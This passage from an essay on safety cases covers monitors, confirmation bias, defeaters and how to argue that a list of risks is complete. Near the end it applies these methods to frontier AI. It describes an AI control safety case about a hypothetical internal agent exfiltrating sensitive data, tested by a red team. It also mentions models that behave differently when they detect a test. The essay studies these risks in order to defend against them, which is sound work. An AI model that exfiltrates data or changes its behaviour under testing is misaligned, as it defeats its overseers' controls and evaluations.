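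A learned monitor for a learned detector is therefore a poor candidate for the p × q bound. A simple light sensor that hands over control at dusk is a better one, because engineers could plausibly show that its design is free of faults. They would still have to argue that darkness is the right condition to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby developed their result with systems such as the one at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in mind. There, a hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of software and only has to shut the reactor down, which is a simpler job than most in traffic.

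Evidence from deployed systems is limited and mixed. No public study appears to have measured how many accidents safety performance indicators or a never-give-up strategy have prevented. Waymo's early suspensions in the November 2026 storms suggest that a company can learn to act on warning signs. However, its alert for dark signals did not help with the 4 July congestion, and Tesla's degradation detector is under investigation for late or missing warnings. These cases suggest monitors help most with assumptions that someone has already identified as fragile.

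### Does writing a safety case bias the search?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias directly affects the fault list, because an engineer whose task is to finish an argument gains nothing from adding a condition in which the detector may fail. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

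The loss of a British military Nimrod gives her objection some support. The aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined work on the safety case. This is a single example, and the safety case was poorly executed, so it can't establish that safety cases generally make people less careful.

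Defenders of safety cases accept the danger and have changed the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced the approach, calls for an active search for defeaters and for countercases, which argue against the claim. Eliminative argumentation goes further: developers start from the negative claim, "the detector is unsafe", and try to refute each reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby's method can represent either form. They also say assessors may commission independent analyses.

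These replies are reasonable, but much depends on who writes the defeaters. If the detector's developers write their own, they can choose the ones they know how to answer, the problem that *Defeater Cards* describes. Refuting the claim that the detector is unsafe also requires a complete list of the ways it could be unsafe, so eliminative argumentation changes the engineer's attitude but still needs the completeness claim. A separate team that earns credit for each serious omission it finds would address Leveson's point more directly. Abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias either, since a company that submits only test results has still chosen which tests to run.

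### Lists of risks for frontier AI models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These models do not have a short list of functions such as "find pedestrians", and users can give them tasks that their developers never considered. It is therefore harder to argue that a list of risks is complete for a frontier model than for a car.

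*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the problem. The case remains incomplete until developers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. The paper adds "contextual doubt" to Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt. This doubt comes from external factors that the developer doesn't control and from assumptions about where people will use the model. The paper suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage doubts about conditions after release. As with the detector, this lets the argument account for omissions without identifying them.

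Another approach is to make the claim much narrower. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers only the risk that a hypothetical AI agent used inside a company might send sensitive data outside it. A red team plays the adversary to test whether the company's controls would stop this. The argument depends on the red team being good enough and on the controls working at least as well in use as in the tests. The narrower claim makes the case possible to examine, much as the restriction to an empty country road did for SMIRK, but a company would need further arguments for every other serious risk.

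OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concerns the period before release. Completeness is harder to argue during training because the model changes while the safety case is in force. A list of risks that was adequate at the start of a run may omit something the model can do a month later, so developers would have to decide in advance when to review the list.

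The statistical methods also work poorly if someone is deliberately looking for a weakness. The 3/N bound and the Good-Turing estimate assume that future events resemble past ones. An attacker, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, can break that assumption after any number of uneventful hours.
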